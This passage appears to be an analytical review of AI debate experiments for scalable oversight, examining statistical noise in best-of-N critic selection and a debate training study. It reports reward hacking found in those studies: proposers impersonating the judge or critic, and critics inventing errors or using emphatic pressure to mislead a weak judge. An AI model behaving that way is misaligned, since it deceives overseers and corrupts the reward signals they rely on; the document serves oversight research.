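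Letting the judge reason before it answered raised accuracy noticeably only when there was no critic. Gould and colleagues conclude that critiques and rebuttals from Sonnet 4.6 give the judge more information than it can work out with extra tokens. The lack of a noticeable gain when there was a critic also makes it less likely that the null result comes from forcing the judge to answer in a single word.

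Agreement among the judges is much weaker evidence than replication, because all the judges can score the same stored solutions and critiques, which don't depend on who will judge them. If the model wrote no critique that exposes the flaw in a popular wrong solution, no judge can reward the critic for finding it. And if the top-ranked solution happens to be correct, every judge that ranks it first benefits from the same luck.

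The loss of information is easy to calculate. Suppose that each judge gives an estimate of critic uplift with the same standard error s, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average over three judges then has a standard error of

s × √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

If s is the error with one judge, the average of three judges with independent errors (ρ = 0) has an error of 0.58s, the same as for three separate experiments. With ρ = 0.8, an invented but plausible figure, the error is 0.93s, so the second and third judges would reduce it by only 7%. They would still protect against the possibility that the result is a quirk of Qwen3.6-35B.

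Changing the debater is a better test, because each model writes its own solutions and critiques. But the questions are still the same, and if they happen to be ones that a better critic can't help with, none of the three debaters will show a gain. The 30 randomly chosen questions come closest to a real replication, because both the questions and the pools are new. They also remove the worry that the result holds only where Sonnet 4.6 usually fails. But a question could enter the set even if the model had solved it 49 times out of 50, and a better critic can barely raise accuracy on such a question.

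### Averaging critiques or searching them

The most useful addition to this evidence is a comment under the original write-up by Jacob Pfau, who is one of the five people who ran the study, so it isn't an outside check. *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, which collects his comments, includes his argument that the original results mix two uses of extra critiques. One is to average the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of how good the solution is. The other is to search for the critique that lowers the score most. Using the same number of samples for each, Pfau found that averaging had a large effect and searching had a minimal one, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

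An invented example shows how much the two uses can differ. A judge compares one correct and one wrong solution and picks the one with the higher score.

In the first case, some critiques mislead the judge. The wrong solution scores 0.5 whatever the critic writes. The correct one scores 0.8 after 70% of critiques and 0.2 after the other 30%, which make a false accusation that the judge believes. With one critique, the correct solution wins 70% of the time. With five, its average score is above 0.5 if at least three of the critiques don't mislead the judge, which happens 84% of the time. But if the critic keeps only the most damaging of the five, the correct solution wins only if none of them misleads the judge, which happens 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

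In the second case, the wrong solution has a real flaw that is hard to find. The correct solution always scores 0.55. The wrong one scores 0.7 after 80% of critiques and 0.1 after the 20% that find the flaw. Averaging five critiques helps very little here, because at least two of them have to find the flaw before the average drops below 0.55, while searching needs only one.

| Chance that the correct solution wins | One critique | Average of five | Most damaging of five |
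|---|---|---|---|
| Some critiques mislead the judge | 70% | 84% | 17% |
| The real flaw is hard to find | 20% | 26% | 67% |

The difference between the two cases grows with the number of critiques. With fifty, averaging picks the correct solution almost every time in the first case and only about 19% of the time in the second. Averaging works when the typical critique moves the judge toward the correct solution. If the decisive objection is rare, searching for it works, as long as the critic can't find equally damaging objections to correct solutions. A real pool of questions probably contains both cases, so the gains from searching in one can cancel the losses in the other.

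The example also suggests why searching might work better with rebuttals. Suppose the proposer can refute the false accusation in the first case, which raises the correct solution's score from 0.2 to 0.6. Its lowest possible score is then above 0.5, so it wins however hard the critic searches. If the proposer can't refute the real flaw in the second case, searching keeps its advantage there. Rebuttals would then remove the harm of searching and leave the benefit, which would fit the exception Pfau found on LiveCodeBench. Pfau doesn't offer this explanation, and it would fail wherever rebuttals can also restore the scores of wrong solutions, as they may on Lean.

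Pfau was surprised by the size of the averaging effect. He notes that recent work had found simple majority voting does as well as more elaborate ways of reaching a consensus, whereas debate-style aggregation scored about 20 points higher. Majority voting counts how often a model gives the same answer, while averaging critiques improves the judge's estimate of each answer, so it can favour a correct answer that the model rarely produces. Older evidence on debate was also discouraging. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Huang and others that found debate no better than majority voting on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of model responses.

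*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports similar evidence from an experiment with images. It compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the arguing model grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. The opponent seemed to help mainly by limiting reward hacking. But debate was only slightly more accurate than an ensemble that had no opponent and combined the same judge's verdicts over random masks of the image.

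The unoptimized critic in the main experiment already has the full benefit of averaging, so critic uplift measures only what searching adds. The null result therefore doesn't show how an optimized critic would compare with a single ordinary critique, which may be all that a training run with little compute can generate for each solution. A developer who skips critic training because of this result may still need to generate several critiques per solution.

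The comparison may also slightly understate the benefit of searching. A Bo(10) critic effectively uses fewer than ten of the 50 critiques, so it loses some of the averaging that Pfau found valuable. The noisier values put more solutions in the wrong order, which would tend to lower accuracy. Measured critic uplift is therefore the gain from searching minus the accuracy lost by averaging less. With a much larger pool of critiques, that loss would almost disappear, and any real benefit of searching would be easier to see.

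### From "no significant uplift" to "adds little"

Reviewing earlier research, Kenton and colleagues cite the experiment as finding that critic rounds improve accuracy but that self-play optimization of the critic "adds little". They don't mention uncertainty. Their citation fairly summarizes the original headline, and one line can't include every qualification. But "adds little" is a claim about the size of an effect, and Gould and colleagues showed only that any effect was within their margins of error. Later in their paper, Gould and colleagues write that their results don't conclusively show whether critic optimization is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

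The missing caveat matters because Kenton and colleagues cite the result to contrast it with their own work, in which they trained both players and concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. If optimizing the critic adds little under best-of-N, the two studies disagree, and the difference between selection and training needs an explanation. But the studies may not disagree if the first experiment was too noisy to detect a moderate benefit.

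## The view that the experiment cannot see a small effect

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment open their write-up with a null result, but halfway through they say that noise leaves their method "not able to identify small critic uplifts". If they are right, a small benefit from optimizing the critic would have produced much the same results as no benefit.

The caveat comes from LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, where a stronger critic had seemed to help. Gould and colleagues checked this gain by calculating 95% confidence intervals with a paired bootstrap. In each repetition, they calculated accuracy with the Bo(m) and Bo(1) critics on the same resampled data. If the resampled pool happens to contain many good solutions, both accuracies rise, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that luck. The intervals still included zero, and the noise grew as the critic's selection got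 stronger.

Gould and colleagues show these intervals only in a chart and don't state how large a gain would be consistent with them. A hypothetical interval from −4 to +12 points includes zero, but also a gain of 10 points, which most developers would want.

They give three reasons why a small uplift is hard to detect. A weakly optimized proposer leaves the critic little room to improve accuracy. A weakly optimized critic hardly changes the order of the solutions. A strongly optimized critic changes the order more but also adds noise. They state these reasons only in words. The formulas and invented pool below, which are not theirs, show how large each effect can be.

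| Solutions in the invented pool | Judge's score after most critiques | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 15 correct | 0.50 | none |
| 10 persuasive but wrong | 0.59 | 0 after the one critique in 20 that finds a counterexample |
| 25 plainly wrong | 0.20 | none |

Under the unoptimized critic, a persuasive wrong solution has a value of 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.56 and ranks above the correct ones. Under a Bo(10) critic, its value falls to 0.95¹⁰ × 0.59 = 0.35, and it ranks below them. Both values assume unlimited critiques.

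### Little room when the proposer selects weakly

A Bo(1) proposer doesn't select, so its accuracy in this pool is 30% whatever the critic does, and critic uplift is zero. If the judge scored every solution perfectly, a Bo(n) proposer's accuracy would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of correct solutions. For p = 0.3 and n = 2, that is 51%. A Bo(2) proposer already reaches 39% with the unoptimized critic, so the optimized critic can add at most 12 points.

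At Bo(10) the ceiling is 97%, but accuracy with the unoptimized critic falls to 11%, because stronger selection puts more weight on the persuasive wrong solutions at the top. The same optimized critic changes the order in the same way as before, but now raises accuracy by more than 85 points.

A single swap shows the same thing. Suppose the best-ranked of 50 solutions is wrong, the second is correct, and the optimized critic swaps them. Accuracy on that question rises by 0.08 points at Bo(2), 3 points at Bo(10) and 11 points at Bo(20). Critic uplift is therefore easier to see with a strongly optimized proposer, but each estimate then depends on the fewest solutions.

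Strong proposer selection doesn't guarantee room for improvement, since a good unoptimized critic may already bring accuracy close to the ceiling. Gould and colleagues suggest that their questions may have been too easy and that harder ones might reveal a benefit. But if a question is so hard that the pool has hardly any correct solutions, the critic has few to move up. The best test questions would have a fair number of correct solutions and some wrong ones that the judge prefers.

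### Weak critics and the order of solutions

The next table shows how the value of a persuasive wrong solution falls as the critic gets stronger, again with unlimited critiques.

| Critic | Value of a persuasive wrong solution | Value of a correct solution | Accuracy of a Bo(10) proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo(1) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Bo(2) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Bo(3) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Bo(4) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 97% |
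| Bo(10) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 97% |

The first two steps lower the win rate but don't change accuracy, because the wrong solutions stay on top. The third step moves all ten of them below the correct solutions at once. In a real pool, different solutions would change places at different critic strengths, so accuracy would rise more gradually. But a weak critic could still have no visible effect on a question where a stronger one has a large effect.

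A strong critic may not change the order either. Suppose solutions have different average scores, but each solution's scores vary around its average in the same way. A stronger critic then lowers every value by the same amount, so the order stays the same however large m is. Optimizing the critic helps only if the worst critiques lower the scores of wrong solutions more than those of correct ones. They do in the invented pool, because only the persuasive wrong solutions have a hidden flaw for a critique to find.

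### The same weight changes create the effect and the noise

On one question, the estimated uplift is

D = Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) yᵢ

where wᵢ and w′ᵢ are the weights of solution i with the unoptimized and the optimized critic, and yᵢ is its label, 1 or 0. Solutions that keep their rank drop out of the sum. If every solution is correct with the same probability p, whatever its rank, then

variance of D ≈ p(1 − p) Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)²

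The uplift and its noise both come from the differences w′ᵢ − wᵢ, so doubling these differences doubles both the expected uplift and its standard error. A critic that only moves more weight therefore has an effect that is no easier to detect. For its effect to be easier to detect, the critic has to be more accurate, moving weight from wrong solutions to correct ones more consistently.

For a Bo(10) proposer, a pool of 50 and p = 0.5, the formula gives these standard errors:

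| What optimizing the critic does to the order | Largest possible gain on the question | Standard error, one question | Standard error, ten such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Swaps the top two solutions | 3 points | 2 points | 0.7 points |
| Moves the top solution to the bottom | 18 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| Produces an order unrelated to the old one | nearly 100 points | 21 points | 7 points |

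If the two critics had been applied to separate pools, the standard error for one question would be 23 points in every row. Pairing therefore removes most of the noise when the critic changes little, but hardly any when it rearranges the whole pool. This fits what Gould and colleagues saw in their bootstrap, where the noise increased with the critic's strength even though they had paired the samples.

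The formula is only approximate. It can overstate the noise, because a useful judge puts correct solutions near the top, and reordering correct solutions adds no noise. It can also understate the noise, because it treats both orders as fixed. If the model wrote new critiques for the same solutions, some of the values would change, and the order might change too.

### When fifty critiques are too few

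The noise in a Bo(10) critic's value for a solution depends on how the scores are distributed, because the scores determine the weights. If the weights were independent of the scores, the value would be √(50/9.5), or 2.3, times as noisy as the unoptimized critic's, since a Bo(10) critic effectively uses about 9.5 of the 50 critiques.

| Judge's scores across the critiques of one solution | Typical error of the Bo(1) value | Typical error of the Bo(10) value |
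|---|---|---|
| 0.59, but 0 after 5% of critiques | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0 after 80% of critiques, otherwise 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The first row is the persuasive wrong solution from the invented pool. Its optimized value is about six times as noisy as its average, because the optimized value depends on whether the 50 critiques include none, one or several that find the counterexample. In the last row most scores are 0, so nearly any ten critiques will include one that finds the flaw, and the optimized value is almost exact.

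When counterexamples are rare, this noise lowers the measured uplift. In the invented pool, each persuasive wrong solution has an 8% chance that none of its 50 critiques finds the counterexample. Such a solution keeps its value of 0.59 and ranks above every correct one. With ten persuasive wrong solutions, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is 55%, and the top-ranked one gets 18% of a Bo(10) proposer's weight. Averaged over many pools of critiques, measured accuracy is about 84%, whereas unlimited critiques would give 97%. The unoptimized critic's accuracy hardly changes, so the measured uplift is about 13 points too low. Increasing m beyond 10 cannot correct this, because selection can't find a critique that the pool doesn't contain.

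The error is worse when the true values are close together. At Bo(4) the values are 0.48 for the persuasive wrong solutions and 0.50 for the correct ones. With only 50 critiques each, 54% of the persuasive wrong solutions would rank above the correct ones.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly keep the best-scoring change to themselves, describes this loss more generally with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. Here S is how far the selected candidate's measured value lies above the average, R is how far its true value does, and h² is the share of the variation in measured values that comes from true differences. Suppose the true values of the solutions have a standard deviation of 0.10. Then h² is 80% if the typical error is 0.05, but only 45% if it is 0.11, in which case more than half of the winner's apparent advantage is luck.

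In the debate experiment, this suggests that the measured benefit is biased towards zero. Ranking errors pull accuracy towards that of a randomly chosen solution. When the optimized values are noisier, the optimized critic loses more accuracy than the unoptimized one, so a true benefit looks smaller than it is. If the errors are large enough, it could even look like harm. The bias mostly disappears on questions where most critiques of a wrong solution already bring its score close to 0, provided that the correct solutions keep higher scores. If the critic can drive those to 0 as well, very small differences decide the order. Gould and colleagues don't report how the scores are distributed on each question, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit their estimates miss.

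### A win rate that looks too high

Ranking errors affect the win rate differently. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

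With normally distributed errors and options of equal true value, the overestimate averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

A Bo(10) proposer chooses among about ten solutions by their noisy values. If the solutions had equal true values and a typical error of 0.05, the win rate would come out about 8 percentage points too high. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, prove that the overestimate for the best of K readings is at most s√(2 ln K), where s measures the noise. This limit holds whatever the true values are, and here it is 11 points. The errors from sampling critiques are independent because each solution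 has its own critiques. Errors that all solutions share, such as those from a judge that is too lenient with everyone, would move all the values together and give no solution an advantage.

This inflation does not affect proposer accuracy, because hidden tests, the Lean checker and the grid comparison decide whether a solution is correct, and none of them influences which solution the proposer selects. A wrong solution that ranks first by luck still counts as wrong. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a case without this separation, in which researchers tune prompts on a set of benchmark questions and report the best score on those same questions. That score overstates how well the tuned system would do on new data. One method the paper compares picks the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another. Tian and colleagues, who improved an AI agent by repeatedly keeping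 the best edit to the software around the model, instead reran each accepted version to get a new score before comparing it with anything else.

The debate experiment may understate how much an optimized critic lowers the proposer's win rate. On questions where rare counterexamples make the optimized values noisier, selection inflates the win rate more with the optimized critic than with the unoptimized one, so the measured drop is smaller than the true drop.

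More simulated draws from the same tree would not remove these errors. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, describes a similar difficulty with decision trees that, like the debate tree, nest steps of averaging and choosing the best branch. He and his co-authors found in 2007 that the most natural estimate of such a tree's value is biased, and that evaluating the nested steps properly takes large samples.

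### Five questions up, one question down

An average close to zero can also hide effects that differ between questions. Gould and colleagues found that optimizing the critic from Bo(1) to Bo(10) raised accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. On these, stronger critics were better at computing numerical counterexamples, the easiest way to convince the judge that a program is wrong. On another question, abc374_e, optimizing the critic lowered accuracy, and even the Bo(10) critic couldn't produce a working counterexample.

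The paper prints two critiques of the same wrong program, and they show how uncertain this search is. The weak one left the judge's score at 0.59, and the strong one lowered it to 0.0. The program comes from a question where optimization helped, and it has to give the expected length of a random walk. A walker starts at the centre of a tree with N arms of length M and moves to a random neighbour at each step until it has visited every point. The program uses the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which its author guessed from a single example. Both critiques test it on two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6. The weak critique also gets 6 but calls the match an accident, while the strong critique gets 4 and calls the formula wrong.

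The right answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first end, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the other end. The formula is therefore wrong on this input, but the sum is also wrong in both critiques. The strong critique reached the right verdict because its mistake happened to produce a number other than 6. A critic that makes such mistakes can also "refute" correct programs, and a search for the lowest score would select those critiques too, unless the judge or a rebuttal catches the error.

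On abc374_e, the wrong program uses a search method that can miss the cheapest combination of two machines when costs rise in steps. The printed critique identifies this weakness, but then works through a supposed failing case and concludes that the program gets it right. Since such critiques demonstrate no flaw, selecting among them may reward whatever else lowers the judge's score. This agrees with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which found that a critic helps on code and logic tasks only when it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

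Another experiment also suggests that selecting arguments may help on some tasks. Elasky and Nakasako report mostly negative results for debate, which did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. But choosing the best of four speeches helped debate in particular on ARC-AGI puzzles. They take this as a sign that training the debaters could change these results, though they call that idea speculative.

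The explanation by counterexamples is plausible, but the split is weak evidence for it. If only noise moved the results, each question that changed would be as likely to rise as to fall, and at least five of six would rise 11% of the time. Picking out the questions that improved also exaggerates their gains. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* works out an extreme case, in which a change is harmful and the noise is as large as the harm. If optimizing the critic lowered accuracy by 5 points and the standard error was also 5 points, it would still appear to help 16% of the time, and the apparent effect in those cases would average about +2.6 points, which is 7.6 points too high.

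### What the average measures

Gould and colleagues write that critic optimization has a significant effect on some questions, but no effect appears in the aggregate. Both can be true even without noise from the pools. Suppose the true uplift is +10 points on five questions, zero on four and −20 on one. The average is +3 points. The variation between questions alone gives it a standard error of 3 points, so a 95% interval for questions of this type would run from about −4 to +10. That interval includes zero even though the critic has a real effect on six of the ten questions. Larger pools of solutions and critiques would not make it narrower.

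The average also depends on which questions are included. With the same invented effects, eight questions where the critic can compute counterexamples and two where nothing changes would average +8 points, while two questions with a gain, three with a loss and five with no change would average −4. Gould and colleagues chose their main questions by how often Sonnet 4.6 solved them, which is weak evidence of whether its critiques can expose the wrong solutions.

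A developer who must use the same critic on every question needs the average uplift over the questions that will come up in training. To learn whether searching for the most damaging critique works at all, researchers would do better to sort questions by whether critics can find working counterexamples, and then measure uplift in each group. They could sort the questions using a separate sample of critiques, running each proposed counterexample through both the suspect program and one known to be correct.

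## The view that the benefit of a critic emerges during training

Training changes what both the proposer and the critic write, and each can adapt to the other over many steps. Selection only picks among critiques that a model has already written, so if a trained critic is useful mainly because it adapts as the proposer changes, an experiment on a fixed pool will miss most of the benefit, however precise its estimates are.

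In a blog post about their debate training experiment, Kenton and colleagues give a reason to expect this, hypothesizing that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit its flaws, however intelligent the source is. A fixed judge paired with a fixed critic is also a fixed source of reward. Over a long training run, a proposer could learn which kinds of wrong solution this critic misses, and a critic in training could learn to catch them. Best-of-N selection doesn't allow this mutual adaptation, because the model writes all 50 solutions before any critic responds.

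*When does debate help a weak judge?* found that rebuttals made no difference to the judge's verdicts, but it explicitly leaves open whether they would help in training.

### The training experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge, a smaller frozen model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, as the experiment requires.

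The same model acts as both proposer and critic, under different prompts. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn of the debate at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each one until the judge reaches a verdict. About half of each batch therefore trains the proposer and half the critic. Both reason privately before they write, and the judge does not see this reasoning.

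Each run limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. Without a limit, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues regard the limit as a compromise, since it can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

They compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone, and with training on the true answers, which gives a rough ceiling.

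| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers.

Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track whether solutions were correct, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters to a developer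 who has no correct answers to check against and so cannot tell when to stop training.

Slower learning may explain some of this stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the proposer, so each step changed the proposer less. A baseline that learned as slowly might also have taken longer to start hacking the judge. Slower learning explains the higher peak less easily, so the 2.1-point difference is better evidence than the stability that the critic itself had an effect.

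### How certain the two points are

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline at 0.9987. To find each run's peak, they moved a window of three evaluation steps along the run and chose the position with the highest lower bound on accuracy. They then pooled the answers from these windows into one group for the four debate runs and another for the three baseline runs. Three of the debate runs had different word limits and the fourth had a different prompt, but Kenton and colleagues judged their training curves and peaks similar enough to combine.

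If c of the T answers in a group are correct, and every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, the group's true accuracy has the distribution

Beta(1 + c, 1 + T − c)

which for thousands of answers is a narrow bell curve centred almost exactly on c/T. They drew 100,000 values from each group's distribution and counted how often the value for debate was higher.

The published intervals are enough to check the result. They imply standard errors of about 0.54 points for debate and 0.45 for the baseline, so the difference of 2.1 points has a standard error of 0.70. The difference is therefore three standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a one-sided normal probability of 0.9987.

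Those standard errors correspond to roughly 6,600 independent answers for debate and 9,600 for the baseline. But when a model answers the same problem several times, its answers tend to be all correct or all wrong. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores this and therefore overstates the certainty of the result. If the effective number of independent answers were a quarter as large, the standard error would double to 1.4 points and the probability would fall to 93%.

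Picking the best window after seeing the results introduces a different error, because the best of several noisy readings is usually too high. This could favour debate, whose accuracy stays near its peak for longer, giving more windows to choose from. Suppose each debate run had ten independent windows of equal true accuracy and each baseline run had three. If the answers were divided evenly among the runs, the reported peak would be about 1.6 points too high for debate and 0.7 for the baseline, and that gap would account for nearly half of the difference. The real bias is probably smaller, since evaluations on the same problems share much of their noise.

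The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs. With only four runs against three, it is hard to tell how much the peaks would change with new random seeds. The critic most likely still gives a modest benefit at the peak, but 0.9987 is too high.

### A critic added and trained at once

Kenton and colleagues compared having no critic with having a critic that learns alongside the proposer. The 2.1-point benefit they found is therefore not critic uplift, because it combines the effect of adding a critic with the effect of optimizing it. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment measured the two effects separately and found that adding a critic often helped.

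| | No critic | Prompted critic | Optimized critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Baseline | More accurate on LiveCodeBench and Lean | No clear further change |
| Training | 72.6% | No better than the baseline, according to a preliminary remark | 74.7% |

If a prompted critic would also have reached 74.7% in training, the two experiments would agree completely. The claim that the benefit emerges only in training therefore depends on the middle cell of the bottom row.

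That cell is based on one sentence in a section on techniques that failed, where Kenton and colleagues write that preliminary debate experiments "permitting draws or using frozen API critics" did no better than the baseline, or did worse. They call joint training essential because of this result. Taken at face value, it implies a critic uplift of at least 2 points at the peak, and probably more later in training.

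The sentence about frozen critics can't support so strong a conclusion, because it gives no accuracy figures or number of runs and doesn't name the critics' model. It also groups these critics with a different change to the rules. A frozen critic reached through an API may differ in skill from the trained one. The right comparison would be a frozen copy of the starting model, with the same prompt and word limit as the critic in training.

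The critic's prompt could matter a lot. The default prompt in this experiment tells the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded, and by the end it rarely did, whichever prompt it had. So one effect of training was to make a cooperative critic adversarial. Gould and colleagues had already made their critic adversarial by forbidding it to concede. If the frozen critics used the honest-broker prompt, they may have failed because they let wrong solutions pass, and a harsher prompt might have fixed that without training.

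The remark conflicts with the null result on optimization and also with the selection results, where adding a prompted critic helped on two of the three task collections. Training might explain the conflict, because a proposer can learn to exploit a frozen critic. But the experiments also use different tasks, and the trained critic reasons privately before it writes, which Sonnet 4.6 could not do.

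### What the trained critic learned

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic became better at winning by matching proposers with critics from slightly earlier or later in training. For about the first quarter of the run, later critics won more often against the same proposer. After that, the critic showed no consistent progress.

It is less clear that the trained critic won by finding more errors. It did point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The blog post says the critic also used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

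A separate test suggests that honest critiques may not be necessary for good solutions. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. They then prompted the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The proposer soon learned to ignore its prompt, while the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors. The judge's verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

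In another test, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy, or its verdict too hard to change. In that case, optimizing a critic would help little even if the critic could locate the errors, which fits the null result under selection.

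The blog post defends using a critic that may lie. Developers would deploy only the proposer's first solution, so the critic can behave like an aggressive defence attorney as long as the solutions improve. This is a fair argument, but it means the critic's win rate is a poor guide to its usefulness.

### Better solutions from a misled judge

In a smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues cite as concurrent work, researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose more than in a run with no critic, but less than in a run rewarded using the true answers. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the run without a critic.

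The critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emphatic language. In the version with two critic speeches, it called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the last, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge began rejecting many more correct solutions.

Accuracy still rose, which is possible because the training method compares each solution's reward with the average reward of several solutions to the same problem. Suppose correct solutions earn 0.90 and wrong ones 0.60 at first, then 0.10 and 0.04 once the critic has learned its attacks. If half of the solutions are correct, a correct one is 0.15 above the average at first and 0.03 above it later. The judge now rejects almost everything, but training still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. Noise can hide the smaller margin more easily, so learning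 will stop if the critic misleads the judge badly enough.

Kenton and colleagues think the starting model had already nearly mastered these problems, so they handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit makes the result harder to generalize. This experiment also lacked a run with a frozen critic, so it cannot measure critic uplift.

### How far selection moves a model

Even a perfect estimate of critic uplift under selection might not predict the uplift in training, since training usually changes a model much more. To calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, let Q(x) be the original probability of an output x and P(x) its probability after selection or training. Then

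KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If selection keeps only outputs from the best fraction q and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, each becomes 1/q times as likely, and the divergence is −log q. For example, keeping the best 37% gives a divergence of about one nat.

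Best-of-n favours high scores more gradually. Let u be the share of original outputs that score lower than a given one. If no scores tie, u has density 1 for a single draw and n·u^(n−1) for the best of n draws, so the logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over selected outputs. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the divergence equals its upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n.

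| | KL divergence | Fraction kept by a simple cut-off with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| Bo(10) | 1.4 nats | 25% |
| Bo(20) | 2.0 nats | 13% |
| Always keeping the top one of 50 stored samples | 3.9 nats | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 10 nats | 0.005% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's 2022 account of its work on tasks such as summarization, where reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to suffer. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats. A pool of 50 samples cannot reach it at any selection strength, because even putting all the weight on one sample is a shift of only log 50, or 3.9 nats, from equal weights.

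These figures don't mean that training has seven times the effect of Bo(10). OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal" and finds that best-of-n yields more improvement than reinforcement learning when the divergence is small. In its experiments on answering questions with a web browser, the best of 64 answers, at about 3.2 nats, beat the model trained with reinforcement learning.

The limit matters most for behaviour that is rare at the start. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that always persuades the judge. Only 0.5% of pools of 50 would contain it. Bo(20) with fresh samples would select it 0.2% of the time, and best-of-n would need about 23,000 samples to select it 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise the trick to that frequency gradually, since every rewarded example makes it slightly more common and gives the next step more examples to reward. The impersonation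 of the judge that spread through the baseline's solutions may have grown this way, and a critic's skill at finding hidden errors could too.

The researchers who ran the smaller experiment warn that best-of-n estimates also have high variance when the rewarded behaviour is rare. In this example, the Bo(20) estimate of the trick's frequency from a pool of 50 would almost always be zero, but it would be 33% if the pool contained the trick once. The standard deviation between pools would be about 2.3 percentage points, more than ten times the true frequency.

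### The case for selection as a preview

Gould and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. The judge hacking they saw at Bo(10) suggests that selection can expose at least some of the problems that arise in training. They also don't expect selection and training to reach the same accuracy. The slope, meaning the change in accuracy per point of win rate, may carry over. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reinforcement learning moved further along the same kind of curve.

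This defence is sensible for flaws that are already common in the model's output. If accuracy falls as soon as the proposer starts selecting for the judge's approval, more pressure in the same direction is unlikely to help. The defence is weaker for flaws that appear later. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, accuracy rose with reward at first and then fell. Anyone who had measured only the rise would have predicted steady improvement and seen little need for a critic.

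Gould and colleagues suggest that optimizing the critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the prompted critic, which it apparently had not done on most of their tasks. The two experiments' results would then be compatible, because a prompted critic could be good enough for the first nat or two of optimization and fail later. Researchers could test this by training a proposer against a frozen critic, saving copies of the proposer along the way, and measuring critic uplift by selection on each copy. If the idea is right, uplift should grow as the proposer learns to exploit the frozen critic.

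### Earlier gains from stronger debaters

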